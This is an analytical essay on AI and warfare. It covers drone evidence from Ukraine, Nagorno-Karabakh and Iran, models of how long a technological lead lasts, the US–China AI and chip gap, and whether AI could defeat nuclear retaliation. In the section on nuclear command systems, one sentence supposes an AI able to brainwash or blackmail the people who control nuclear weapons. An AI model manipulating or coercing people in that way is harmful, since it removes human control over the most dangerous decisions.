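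Weisiger's main historical example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the French and British about where the main attack would come, and sent their tanks through the Ardennes while Allied forces moved into the Low Countries. If the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner and sent troops to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. Weisiger concludes that an AI might have found Germany the best possible gamble, but it would still have been a gamble. AI on the French side might have worsened Germany's odds by spotting the German columns earlier.

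The example is awkward for the sceptics, because Germany took the gamble anyway and it worked. Uncertainty about whether an attack will succeed prevents war only if leaders are unwilling to take the risk, and an AI that raised a bold plan's odds from poor to fair might tempt some leaders to try it.

Physical limits also constrain what clever planning can achieve. Against defenders who disperse, use cover and give up ground to gain time, Weisiger thinks an AI could find the way through with the fewest losses, but it "would still be far from free". He accepts that superhuman speed might change more than superhuman planning, because fast swarms could overwhelm local defences. But he argues that the enemy would make any successful weapon its main target and that modern firepower would destroy the machines quickly, so an army would constantly have to replace them. If it started with 100,000 drones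 and lost 10,000 a day, after ten days it could fight only as fast as its factories could build more, however good its software was.

This is a strong argument about long wars, but it is weaker if a state wants only an island or a strip of border and has stockpiled enough drones to take it in a week.

### Attack and defence on land and at sea

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, guesses that if both sides had advanced AI, it would favour the defender on land. An army that wants territory has to cross open ground, where it is easier to see and hit than troops who stay in prepared positions. Better sensors and more accurate weapons make the crossing more dangerous. The attacker can use the same technology to fire at the defenders, but Fearon sees no reason why that should help the attacker more than it helps the defenders to fire at the advancing troops. He adds that AI could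 give defenders far more sophisticated, remotely controlled mines.

Fearon also expects cyber operations to make armies less confident. Any complicated operation becomes riskier if a commander cannot rule out that the enemy has broken into the army's communications. Since the state that starts a war has to carry out such an operation at a time it chooses, Fearon thinks that roughly equal cyber abilities could be "a mild force for peace".

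An attacker would gain the most if that equality ended. If one state could remove every enemy intrusion from its own networks and disable the enemy's communications and targeting, its conventional forces could become much more powerful, at least for a while. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic or whether a state could do it without the enemy noticing in advance.

His other example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan. AI could help China find and destroy American forces in the western Pacific at the start of the war. Chinese missiles already threaten those forces, and better targeting would increase the threat. The attacker's need to cross ground doesn't protect the defender much here, because missiles and long-range drones can destroy airfields and ships without any soldiers advancing. But China would still have to send troops across the strait, where they would be exposed to the same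 kinds of weapons.

So AI could make territory harder to take but military forces easier to destroy. Fearon thinks the United States could reduce the danger to its forces with submarines, mobile launchers and bombers that are hard to track, but this takes time. The defender would be worst off if the attacker's AI improved faster than the defender could rearrange its forces.

### What has happened in Ukraine

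The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of how cheap drones affect attack and defence. The Center for a New American Security's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), which covers the war up to August 2023, concluded that drones had changed the battlefield without revolutionising it. At that time, drones were most useful for finding targets, and artillery still did most of the damage. Drones made it hard to gather troops or achieve surprise, but long bombardments could still make gradual advances possible.

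Drones have become much more important since then. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that they now cause 70–80 percent of Russian casualties, whereas artillery and bombs caused most of them in 2022 and 2023. He counts more than 800,000 successful Ukrainian drone strikes in 2025, about a third of them against soldiers. Ukraine said it hit nearly 180,000 military targets in May 2026, or about 5,800 a day. Ferguson also says that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000–20,000 drones a day. These figures would mean one hit for every two or three drones, which seems high given that Russia is jamming them and shooting at them. Most of the numbers come from the Ukrainian side, so the trend is more reliable than the totals.

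Neither army has turned this destruction into a large advance. A zone about 20 miles wide separates them, and Ferguson writes that people there often survive for only minutes. In June 2026 he wrote that Russia could no longer advance and might be losing territory. The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, claims that Ukraine has recaptured 590 square kilometres in 2026, about 0.1% of the country.

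This is what we would expect from Fearon's argument about crossing ground. Ferguson instead attributes it to Russian incompetence and Ukraine's better technology, and both have surely contributed. But Ukraine had trouble attacking too. Its summer 2023 counteroffensive ran into Russian drones of a type Ukrainians had pioneered. If Russian incompetence were the whole explanation, Ukraine should have found it easier to advance.

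The war also offers little evidence that drones let a state conquer territory without losing many soldiers. Ferguson estimates that Russia loses 35,000 soldiers a month and recruits about 29,000. In the bargaining model, a state becomes more aggressive if robots reduce its losses from fighting. But so far Russia has needed soldiers to take and hold ground, and drones have made that work deadlier. This could change if ground robots became good enough to replace infantry.

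Drones have helped Ukraine attack beyond the front. Its long-range models can hit targets up to 1,000 miles away, and strikes on the oil industry have forced Russia to ration fuel and restrict exports. Ukraine can do great harm to the Russian economy without seizing any Russian territory.

Countermeasures came quickly, as Weisiger would expect. By 2023 both armies were jamming drones, hanging wire nets and tracking down the operators. Drone makers responded with some drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, and others that use AI to steer themselves over the last part of the flight. Ferguson says Ukrainian manufacturers, who work directly with front-line units, now bring out new versions within weeks.

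AI that takes over for the last part of a drone's flight is still far from a swarm. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between software that guides a weapon over the last stretch to its target, software that controls it throughout an engagement, and software that coordinates many weapons at once. The Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 seem to have gone beyond the first kind, since their operators no longer controlled them. But *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) still describes the cheap drones in Ukraine and the Middle East as semi-autonomous.

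Coordination between drones is harder to judge. In 2023 both sides in Ukraine used what CNAS calls "stacks", in which several human operators coordinated their drones through software networks or ordinary communications. Ferguson describes newer Ukrainian "drone walls" that coordinate thousands of machines, increasingly under AI control. He also points to Chinese displays with more than 30,000 drones in formation, but those drones don't face jamming or enemy fire. The war therefore provides much more evidence about cheap drones in large numbers than about swarms. CNAS thought that greater autonomy and better networks might one day bring a real revolution.

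### Nagorno-Karabakh and Iran

Azerbaijan's victory in Nagorno-Karabakh shows that drones can also help an attacker. In 44 days in the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan retook much of the territory that Armenian forces held in and around the region. Its Turkish-made TB2 drones destroyed tanks, artillery and air defences. In 2022, the same model helped Ukraine defend Kyiv by bombing Russian columns advancing on the city.

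The opponents probably made the difference. The Armenian side had few modern drones and relied on older air defences that worked poorly against Azerbaijan's drones. Weisiger makes a similar point about the Iraq War, in which an army unprepared for modern battle did badly against an elite one. He expects AI to widen that gap but to bring smaller gains against an advanced military. Jack Watling, a military analyst whom Davis quotes, thought Nagorno-Karabakh showed that the difficulty for any army is to reach its objective with enough strength left to take it, and then to stay there without constant losses.

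Whether great powers would resemble Ukraine or the Armenian forces depends on how well they prepare. Ferguson thinks the United States is badly behind. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027, which he estimates is about a twentieth of Ukraine's output. He thinks China is the most likely winner from AI and drones because of its manufacturing, though it has not fought a war since 1979 and lacks the combat data needed to train military AI. If he is right, a war in the next few years could be more one-sided than the sceptics expect.

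In its war on Iran, which began in early 2026, the United States used AI in planning a conventional air campaign that had hit more than 13,000 targets by mid-April. American forces used it to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan groups of strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Csernatoni (2026) writes in *The Fog of AI War* that AI has come to dominate the fighting in Iran, as it has in Ukraine and Gaza.

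Yet hitting thousands of targets did not bring the United States victory over Iran. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, considers the war another failure of strategic air power, even with the help of AI. Ferguson agrees that the United States failed, but he thinks it should have won and blames its reliance on expensive crewed weapons and its lack of large AI-directed drone forces. With tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day, he argues, it could have destroyed many more Iranian launchers and boats, protected the Gulf's oil facilities and possibly kept the Strait of Hormuz open.

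The war cannot settle that disagreement, because the United States did not have the force that Ferguson describes. But it does show that a state can plan strikes with AI, hit a weaker enemy thousands of times and still fall short of its aims. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Ferguson's ranking of the winners and losers from AI explicitly excludes nuclear weapons.

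## How fast rivals catch up

A new weapon gives a state an advantage only until its rivals get it too or learn to counter it. In the bargaining model, cheap robots raised the risk of war most while only one side had them. A state's lead in AI research is a poor guide to how long it will be the only side with a new weapon. A state whose laboratories are nine months ahead might be the only one with drone swarms for two years, or it might never be.

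### The period of sole possession

Call the state that first develops the AI for a weapon the leader, and its rival the follower. Three lengths of time matter:

- D is the follower's delay, or how much later it develops the same AI.
- L is the leader's fielding time, or how long it takes to turn the AI into a trained force large enough to affect a war.
- F is the follower's fielding time.

If the leader has the AI at month 0, it has the force at month L. The follower has the AI at month D and the force at month D + F. The leader's period of sole possession is therefore

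D + F − L

Suppose the follower is nine months behind in AI. The leader takes 30 months to build its drones, test them and train its units as a swarm force. The follower takes only 24 months because it has more drone factories and can skip designs that failed for the leader, so it has its own force at month 33. The leader is therefore the only one with a swarm force for three months, despite its nine-month lead in AI. The table shows several variations of this example.

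| Case | D | F | L | Sole possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 24 | 30 | 3 months |
| Follower gets the AI sooner | 6 | 24 | 30 | None |
| Fielding takes both sides a year longer | 9 | 36 | 42 | 3 months |
| Follower struggles to build the drones | 9 | 48 | 30 | 27 months |
| AI speeds up the leader's factories | 9 | 24 | 12 | 21 months |
| Cyber weapon that needs no factories | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 months |

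The period disappears if the follower makes up its whole lag in AI during fielding. If the follower were only four months behind in AI, it would have swarms two months before the leader. The period grows if the follower is slower at building and training, or if the leader gets much faster. Delays that affect both sides equally postpone the period without shortening it.

The formula assumes that the follower waits for the AI before it starts building. It could instead build drones and train units while its programmers catch up. If it started at month 3 and again took 24 months, it would be ready at month 27, before the leader, provided the new software worked on the drones it had already built.

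The leader can also stay ahead after rivals get drones, by having more or better ones. Under Lanchester's square law, 20,000 drones are four times as strong as 10,000 of the same kind.

### How followers learn

Espionage can help a rival catch up sooner, as Soviet spying did during the American atomic monopoly. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from the American research organisation MITRE, calls China's approach to military technology "absorptive". China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), put most of their technical effort into using inventions from elsewhere. They buy foreign systems, steal designs and take equipment apart to see how it works. They also draw on China's commercial companies, under a policy called military-civil fusion.

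Developers can learn from a rival's AI through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown AI capabilities from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They think distillation deserves particular attention. But distillation works only while the follower can use the leader's model, and a government planning a military surprise would probably keep its best model secret.

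Commercial parts make simple swarms easy to copy. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone analyst, wrote for the Modern War Institute in 2024 that a team at the US Naval Postgraduate School had built a swarm of 50 drones from off-the-shelf technology almost a decade earlier. The drones communicated over Wi-Fi. In February 2024 the Russian manufacturer Geoscan released a starter kit of ten quadcopters for practising with swarm software.

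Followers can avoid some of the leader's failed experiments by reading published research. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. By February 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had briefly matched the best American system, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). DeepSeek also published a paper on how it trained the model, which helped other laboratories that wanted to do the same.

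Rivals can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on a broad index of capabilities compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so among the great powers, Russia may benefit most from them. A Russian cyber unit could use a model a few months behind the best closed ones without Russia having to train it.

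Finally, armies copy what they see in battle, as Russia did with small attack drones in Ukraine. But a rival can learn this way only after someone has used the weapon. If the leading country saves its drone swarms for the first day of a war, its enemy can't study them in combat beforehand.

### Money, organisation and complexity

These channels help some followers more than others. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how fast states adopt a new way of fighting depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Money is less of an obstacle if the technology also has commercial uses, because civilian buyers help pay for its development. But money may not be enough to bring about organisational change, which can require an army to retrain its units, promote different people and abandon methods on which its senior officers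 built their careers.

In Horowitz's theory, an expensive innovation that fits existing routines spreads first to rich states. An innovation that requires deep reorganisation can leave an established power behind, even one that can easily afford the equipment. Aircraft carriers are both expensive and hard to organise around, and few navies have mastered them.

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. This challenges the view, held by many scholars, that rising states enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can copy what others paid to invent. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to build fighters as good as American ones.

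Small flaws cause much of the difficulty in catching up. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with only one engine. Small error rates also matter in software. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis describe 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code as a relatively small error rate, but at that rate a million-line program has 5,900 defects. A spy who steals the program also gets its defects, and may not get the records that explain them. In *Is China’s Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), the Gillis conclude that a state with stolen designs still needs a long and expensive process of trial and error.

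Some of this evidence is dated. China has since put domestic engines in its J-20 fighter, and AI that can write and check code should make software defects less of an obstacle. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts the Gillis' argument for very advanced systems that draw on many industries, but doubts that it applies to much of the other technology that armies copy.

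Both theories can be right, but about different kinds of swarm. Horowitz's theory fits large groups of small, identical drones. Any great power can afford these, and the parts are commercially available, so the follower's main difficulty is reorganising its forces to use them.

The Gillis' theory fits swarms of stealthy aircraft, or swarms that combine vehicles in the air, on the surface and underwater. Kallenborn expects basic swarms to spread widely but advanced ones much more slowly. The swarms that rivals copy quickly may therefore not be the ones that would most upset the balance of power. A network of underwater drones that could track missile submarines would be much harder to copy than a few hundred quadcopters.

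### The United States and China in 2026

Estimates of China's lag in AI vary with the test. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as Business Today reported, found that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model leading by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. But CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. On DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, it performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but it did worse on CAISI's, some of which were not public.

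Much the same happened in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's assumed lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. A week later, British and American evaluators reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

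China then improved quickly. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI compared a Chinese model released in October with an American one released in June. The two models did about equally well on three simulated computer networks, though neither completed the hardest.

Most of this evidence is consistent with a lag of four to eight months. That is close to the longer record. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so the real gap could be larger if a laboratory gave its government a stronger, unreleased model.

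China is much further behind in computing capacity. Analysts often measure this in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia about 23 million. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the gap at roughly 25 times and think Huawei is unlikely to close it by 2030.

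Individual data centres show a similar gap. In November 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate's 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range would leave Horinger far behind.

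Imports could quickly increase China's computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

China can build drones despite a shortage of large chips, because drones can run their software on much smaller chips. The shortage matters more for training new models and for running thousands of copies at once, for example to search enemy networks for weaknesses. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would soon match American models but not America's total computing capacity.

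In drone manufacturing, China leads the United States. A single Chinese company, DJI, makes most of the world's commercial drones, whereas even the Pentagon's planned output for 2027 is a small fraction of Ukraine's. The factories, suppliers and engineers behind commercial quadcopters are a large part of what a state would need to make weapons that can survive jamming, although the quadcopters themselves are not such weapons.

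The PLA is also trying to buy AI quickly. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 of its AI-related requests for bids from 2023 and 2024. Most of those they studied in detail had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and many seemed aimed at companies outside the traditional arms industry. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

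Probasco and her co-authors found no requests for a major weapons system, and a request does not show that a working weapon exists. The small contracts suggest that the PLA is experimenting widely, which might help it discover new ways to fight, but they do not show that it has reorganised around the results.

PLA writers see obstacles of the kind Horowitz described. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from journals linked to the PLA, whose writers complain of scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI. Journal articles may not reflect what units do, but these weaknesses would lengthen China's fielding time even if its factories were ready.

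If China is four to eight months behind in AI but takes 24 months to field a swarm while the United States takes 30, as in the example, the United States would have swarms to itself for at most two months. China might even have them two months earlier. These fielding times are invented, and there are no reliable public estimates of the real ones. But the calculation shows why the country with the better AI might not be the first with a large swarm of cheap drones. The American advantage is probably greater in advanced aircraft, which are harder to build, and in cyber operations, where turning a lead in AI into a lead in weapons does not require factories.

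### Could a short lead keep growing?

So far D has been fixed. But if AI speeds up AI research, the leader might use its better models to build even better ones, and the follower might fall further behind every month.

Suppose the leader's AI becomes capable enough to triple the speed of research when the AI for a revolutionary swarm is still 36 months away at the old speed. The leader now needs only 12 months. The follower's AI reaches the same level nine months after the leader's. If the follower's research also triples in speed, it has the swarm AI at month 21, still nine months behind.

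The gap in ability widens during those nine months, though the delay for any given weapon does not grow. By the time the follower reaches the level at which research speeds up, the leader has made 27 months' worth of further progress. If the leader can use that progress before the follower repeats it, a nine-month lead may be a much bigger military advantage than it is today.

The leader has sole possession for longer if the follower gets a smaller boost from AI. If AI makes the follower's research only 1.5 times as fast, the last stretch takes 24 months and ends at month 33, a delay of 21 months instead of nine. With the original fielding times, the period of sole possession rises from three months to 15.

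A shortage of chips could make one country's AI research slower than its rival's, because automated researchers need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. China's lack of chips is therefore a bigger problem for the sceptics than its lag in current models suggests. If two countries had nearly equal models, one could still pull ahead by running 25 times as many automated researchers, although its research would probably not be 25 times as fast.

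Distillation and espionage help the follower catch up. If the leader keeps releasing better models, the follower can learn from them and use them in its own research. A leader that stops releasing them would keep more of its advantage but lose the income they bring in.

The record so far does not show a runaway lead. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have improved at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. This does not rule out faster progress in military terms, since a point on the index need not always have the same military value. AISI's finding that open-weight models have moved closer to the frontier in cyber operations is also evidence against a growing lead. But both records come mostly from a period when people did most of the research, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if AI did nearly all of it.

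The main reply to the objection is that armies still need factories, tests and training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that the buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average to go from the start of the outer shell to nearly full operation, which gives some idea of the time involved. A drone factory is a different kind of project, but it too needs equipment, power and suppliers. Commanders would then have to test how the swarm behaves when an enemy jams it, and thinking cannot fully replace those trials.

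Slow construction helps the follower if it can see the leader's factories going up and start building its own. If construction simply delays both sides by the same two years, the leader has sole possession for as long as before. Early detection is plausible for large sites, since Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment. The follower is less likely to gain if the leader hides production in ordinary workshops or uses AI to automate its factories long before the follower can.

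The reply is weakest when the drones already exist. Suppose both countries own hundreds of thousands of separately piloted drones, and the leader develops software that lets them operate as a swarm. It might install the software in a few weeks, after testing it in simulation and on a small number of drones. The follower could do the same once it had equivalent software, so the leader would be the only one with swarms for about as long as the follower lagged in AI, whether that was nine months or 21.

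## Nuclear retaliation and what AI would have to do to defeat it

Even a long monopoly on military AI may be of limited use against a rival with nuclear weapons. An army normally has to defeat the enemy's forces before it can threaten the enemy's cities. Nuclear missiles remove that step, so a country that has lost all its tanks, aircraft and drones can still destroy the winner's capital. Fearon takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling and builds his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues around it.

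Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, about 7 percent of America's, and a tiny economy compared with either. Before 1945, a country like that could have resisted a determined great power only with another great power's help. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons now make North Korea quite secure against invasion. America's thousands of extra warheads don't change this, and its superiority has not stopped Kim Jong Un from developing nuclear weapons. Even if AI gave the United States a much larger economy and excellent drone swarms, Kim could still threaten to destroy a city in response to any attempt to overthrow him.

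North Korea is an imperfect test because other things protect it too. China is its ally, and Fearon acknowledges that Seoul is dangerously exposed to conventional missiles. Nobody invaded North Korea in the half-century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. Its arsenal may also be less safe than the example requires. A 2022 memo for the Stanton Foundation argued that advanced states could already find, or would soon be able to find, the mobile launchers that North Korea and China rely on.

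The example supports the claim that a weak state can deter a much stronger one as long as enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. To escape retaliation, the attacker would have to destroy the weapons, cut them off from the people who can order their use, or shoot the missiles down in flight. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make this possible. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large lead in AI might manage it by the mid-2030s.

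### How sure an attacker would have to be

Suppose a government is considering a disarming strike. Success would be worth G to it and failure would cost it D, both compared with not attacking. If the chance of success is p, the strike is worth pG − (1 − p)D on average. This is positive only if

p > D/(G + D)

If the harm from losing several cities (D) is 99 times the benefit of disarming the rival (G), the strike must have more than a 99 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. The threshold is lower if the government expects the enemy to attack anyway, because then waiting is dangerous too.

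An attacker that is likely to find any given weapon may still be unlikely to find them all. Suppose the enemy has 12 missile submarines at sea, and the attacker's chance of finding each one doesn't depend on whether it finds the others.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all 12 | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.12 |
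| 99.92% | 99% | 0.01 |

The attacker also has to sink the submarines it finds. If it had a 99 percent chance of finding each of the 12 submarines and a 99 percent chance of sinking each one it found, it would have only a 79 percent chance of sinking all 12.

Detections would probably not be independent. A new sensor might work against every submarine of one design, or a flaw in its software might make it miss them all. In the extreme case, the attacker finds either all 12 submarines or none, so a 95 percent chance of finding each one is also a 95 percent chance of finding the whole fleet. That is much higher than the 54 percent for independent detections, but still below 99 percent. The chance of finding every submarine can never be higher than the chance of finding the one that is hardest to detect.

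Failure is also worse when the chances of finding each submarine are linked. If they are independent, an attacker that fails has usually missed only one submarine, but an attacker that will find either all of them or none has a 5 percent chance of facing the whole fleet.

Nobody could measure these percentages reliably. If a president's advisers see a one-in-twenty chance that the enemy has learned to fool the tracking system, they can't promise more than about a 95 percent chance of success, even if the system has never missed a submarine in an exercise. Fearon doesn't see how even AGI, as he broadly defines it, could reliably estimate the odds, because the strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that no one could rehearse against the real target.

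There is also disagreement about how much an attacker would gain by destroying most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study AI and nuclear deterrence at the Carnegie Endowment, described two views to 80,000 Hours. Most academics hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent could devastate the attacker. US policy has long been to try to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

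An attacker that destroyed 295 of a rival's 300 weapons would fail by the first standard but might succeed by the second. Leaders who use the second standard put D lower. If D is 9G instead of 99G, any chance of success above 90 percent is enough.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Even at its peak, the American network of seabed microphones could place a submarine only within a radius of about 97 kilometres, according to Finabel (2026), a European army-cooperation body. Patrol aircraft then had to search an area nearly as large as Belgium.

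AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals that mean little separately, such as engine noise, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and surface wakes detected by satellite radar. Underwater drones could then investigate. Graham and Singer report in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is already building a five-layer network of sensors across the western Pacific, from the seabed to space.

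Specialists who have examined each technology are less impressed. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) considered quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar (equipment that listens without sending out sound) would improve detection. He expects the improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

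Better sensors can also protect submarines. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) argues that they will mainly help defenders, because a navy can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean. American submarines hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open water. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they patrol closer to home, where friendly aircraft, mines and attack submarines can threaten enemy forces searching for them. Stefanick expects all three countries to keep reliable submarine forces for at least 20 years.

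The Cold War gives some reason for caution, because it shows that a great power can be slow to notice or fix a weakness in its most important weapons. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says this never gave the United States the ability to carry out a disarming strike.

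A navy in that position today could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or send out drones that imitate one. Fearon also relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which AI seems better suited to finding. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training image-recognition software. The attacker only has to narrow each truck's location to an area it has enough warheads to cover.

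That area depends on how far the truck can drive after the attacker last sees it. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Roads and terrain make the real area smaller. Doubling the truck's speed would quadruple the area, so driving faster is a countermeasure that needs no AI. But if the attacker's missiles arrived in ten minutes instead of 30, the area would be a ninth as large.

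Lalwani mentions other simple countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks and moving at night or under cloud. Night and cloud offer little protection from radar satellites. Decoys are a bigger problem for the attacker, which would have to use warheads on them or risk missing a real launcher. In a crisis, the defender could also attack satellites to open gaps in their coverage, though that would be provocative.

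### Why more sensor data may not be enough

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, disputes in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI could see through decoys by combining data from more sensors. Lin (2025) explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that Geist's argument has two parts.

The first concerns deception. If the enemy has planted some of the data, an analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore. More data can't reliably supply that theory, because the new data may be false too. A review in Insight Turkey calls the "fog of war machine", which could plant such data, one of the book's most inventive ideas.

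The other part concerns the computing problem that Heitzenrater and his co-authors also raised. Suppose satellites detect 30 objects, each of which might be a launcher or a decoy. There are about a billion ways to label them, and each additional object doubles that number. More sensor readings rule out some of these possibilities, but the computer also has to reconcile each new reading with the others. It has to finish before the launchers move, and Geist argues that the work can grow faster than any available increase in computing power.

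Lin accepts that this still allows a good guess, as it does with hidden tanks. But a good guess is less useful in a disarming strike. An army could win a battle by destroying nine in ten tanks, but if a strike destroys nine in ten nuclear launchers, a single survivor might still destroy a city.

Geist's more practical argument is a better reason for confidence than the mathematics. Because the defender knows its own forces, it can test a decoy against a copy of the enemy's sensors and improve it, while the attacker has to guess what the decoys will look like.

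Military leaders have expected too much from sensors before. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. That period has passed, but the Modern War Institute reports that both armies in Ukraine have used large numbers of decoys to make each other waste ammunition.

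### Stopping the order to launch

An attacker could also try to stop the launch order from reaching the weapons. Winter-Levy thinks AI-assisted cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems. They might disable early-warning systems or delay orders while the attacker destroyed submarines and launchers. Fearon points out that the damage to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy repaired its systems.

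The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, and fixed and mobile command centres. Some countries' bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. An attacker can't safely test its malware on the real networks, because the defender might discover the test and mistake it for the start of an attack.

Fearon recommends keeping nuclear systems more strictly air-gapped, which means physically separating them from outside networks, and using codes printed on paper. Air gaps are imperfect, since the Stuxnet worm damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection. But nuclear weapons can work with very little computing. Goldstein and Salib (2025) observe in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the first bombs contained no computers, and that missiles can run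 on technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognise.

Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet-era system that can pass launch authority down if an attack cuts off the leadership. These arrangements make retaliation harder to prevent, but they also add ways for a nuclear war to start by mistake.

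Governments could weaken this protection themselves. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems. This could give an attacker new software to deceive.

Fearon has no answer for how nuclear deterrence would survive an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, but he doubts that deterrence would then be among a country's five biggest problems.

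### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Missile defence would be easier after a strike had destroyed most of the enemy's weapons, but perhaps still too difficult. Winter-Levy estimates that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one submarine survived with 100 warheads and the defence had a 95 percent chance of stopping each, five would get through on average. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all 100, the defence would need to be 99.99 percent reliable against each one.

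Current missile defences fall far short of what defeating nuclear retaliation would require. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead, it would use them all on 11 warheads. Even if one miss didn't make another more likely, it would have only a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11. Winter-Levy mentions a possible system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

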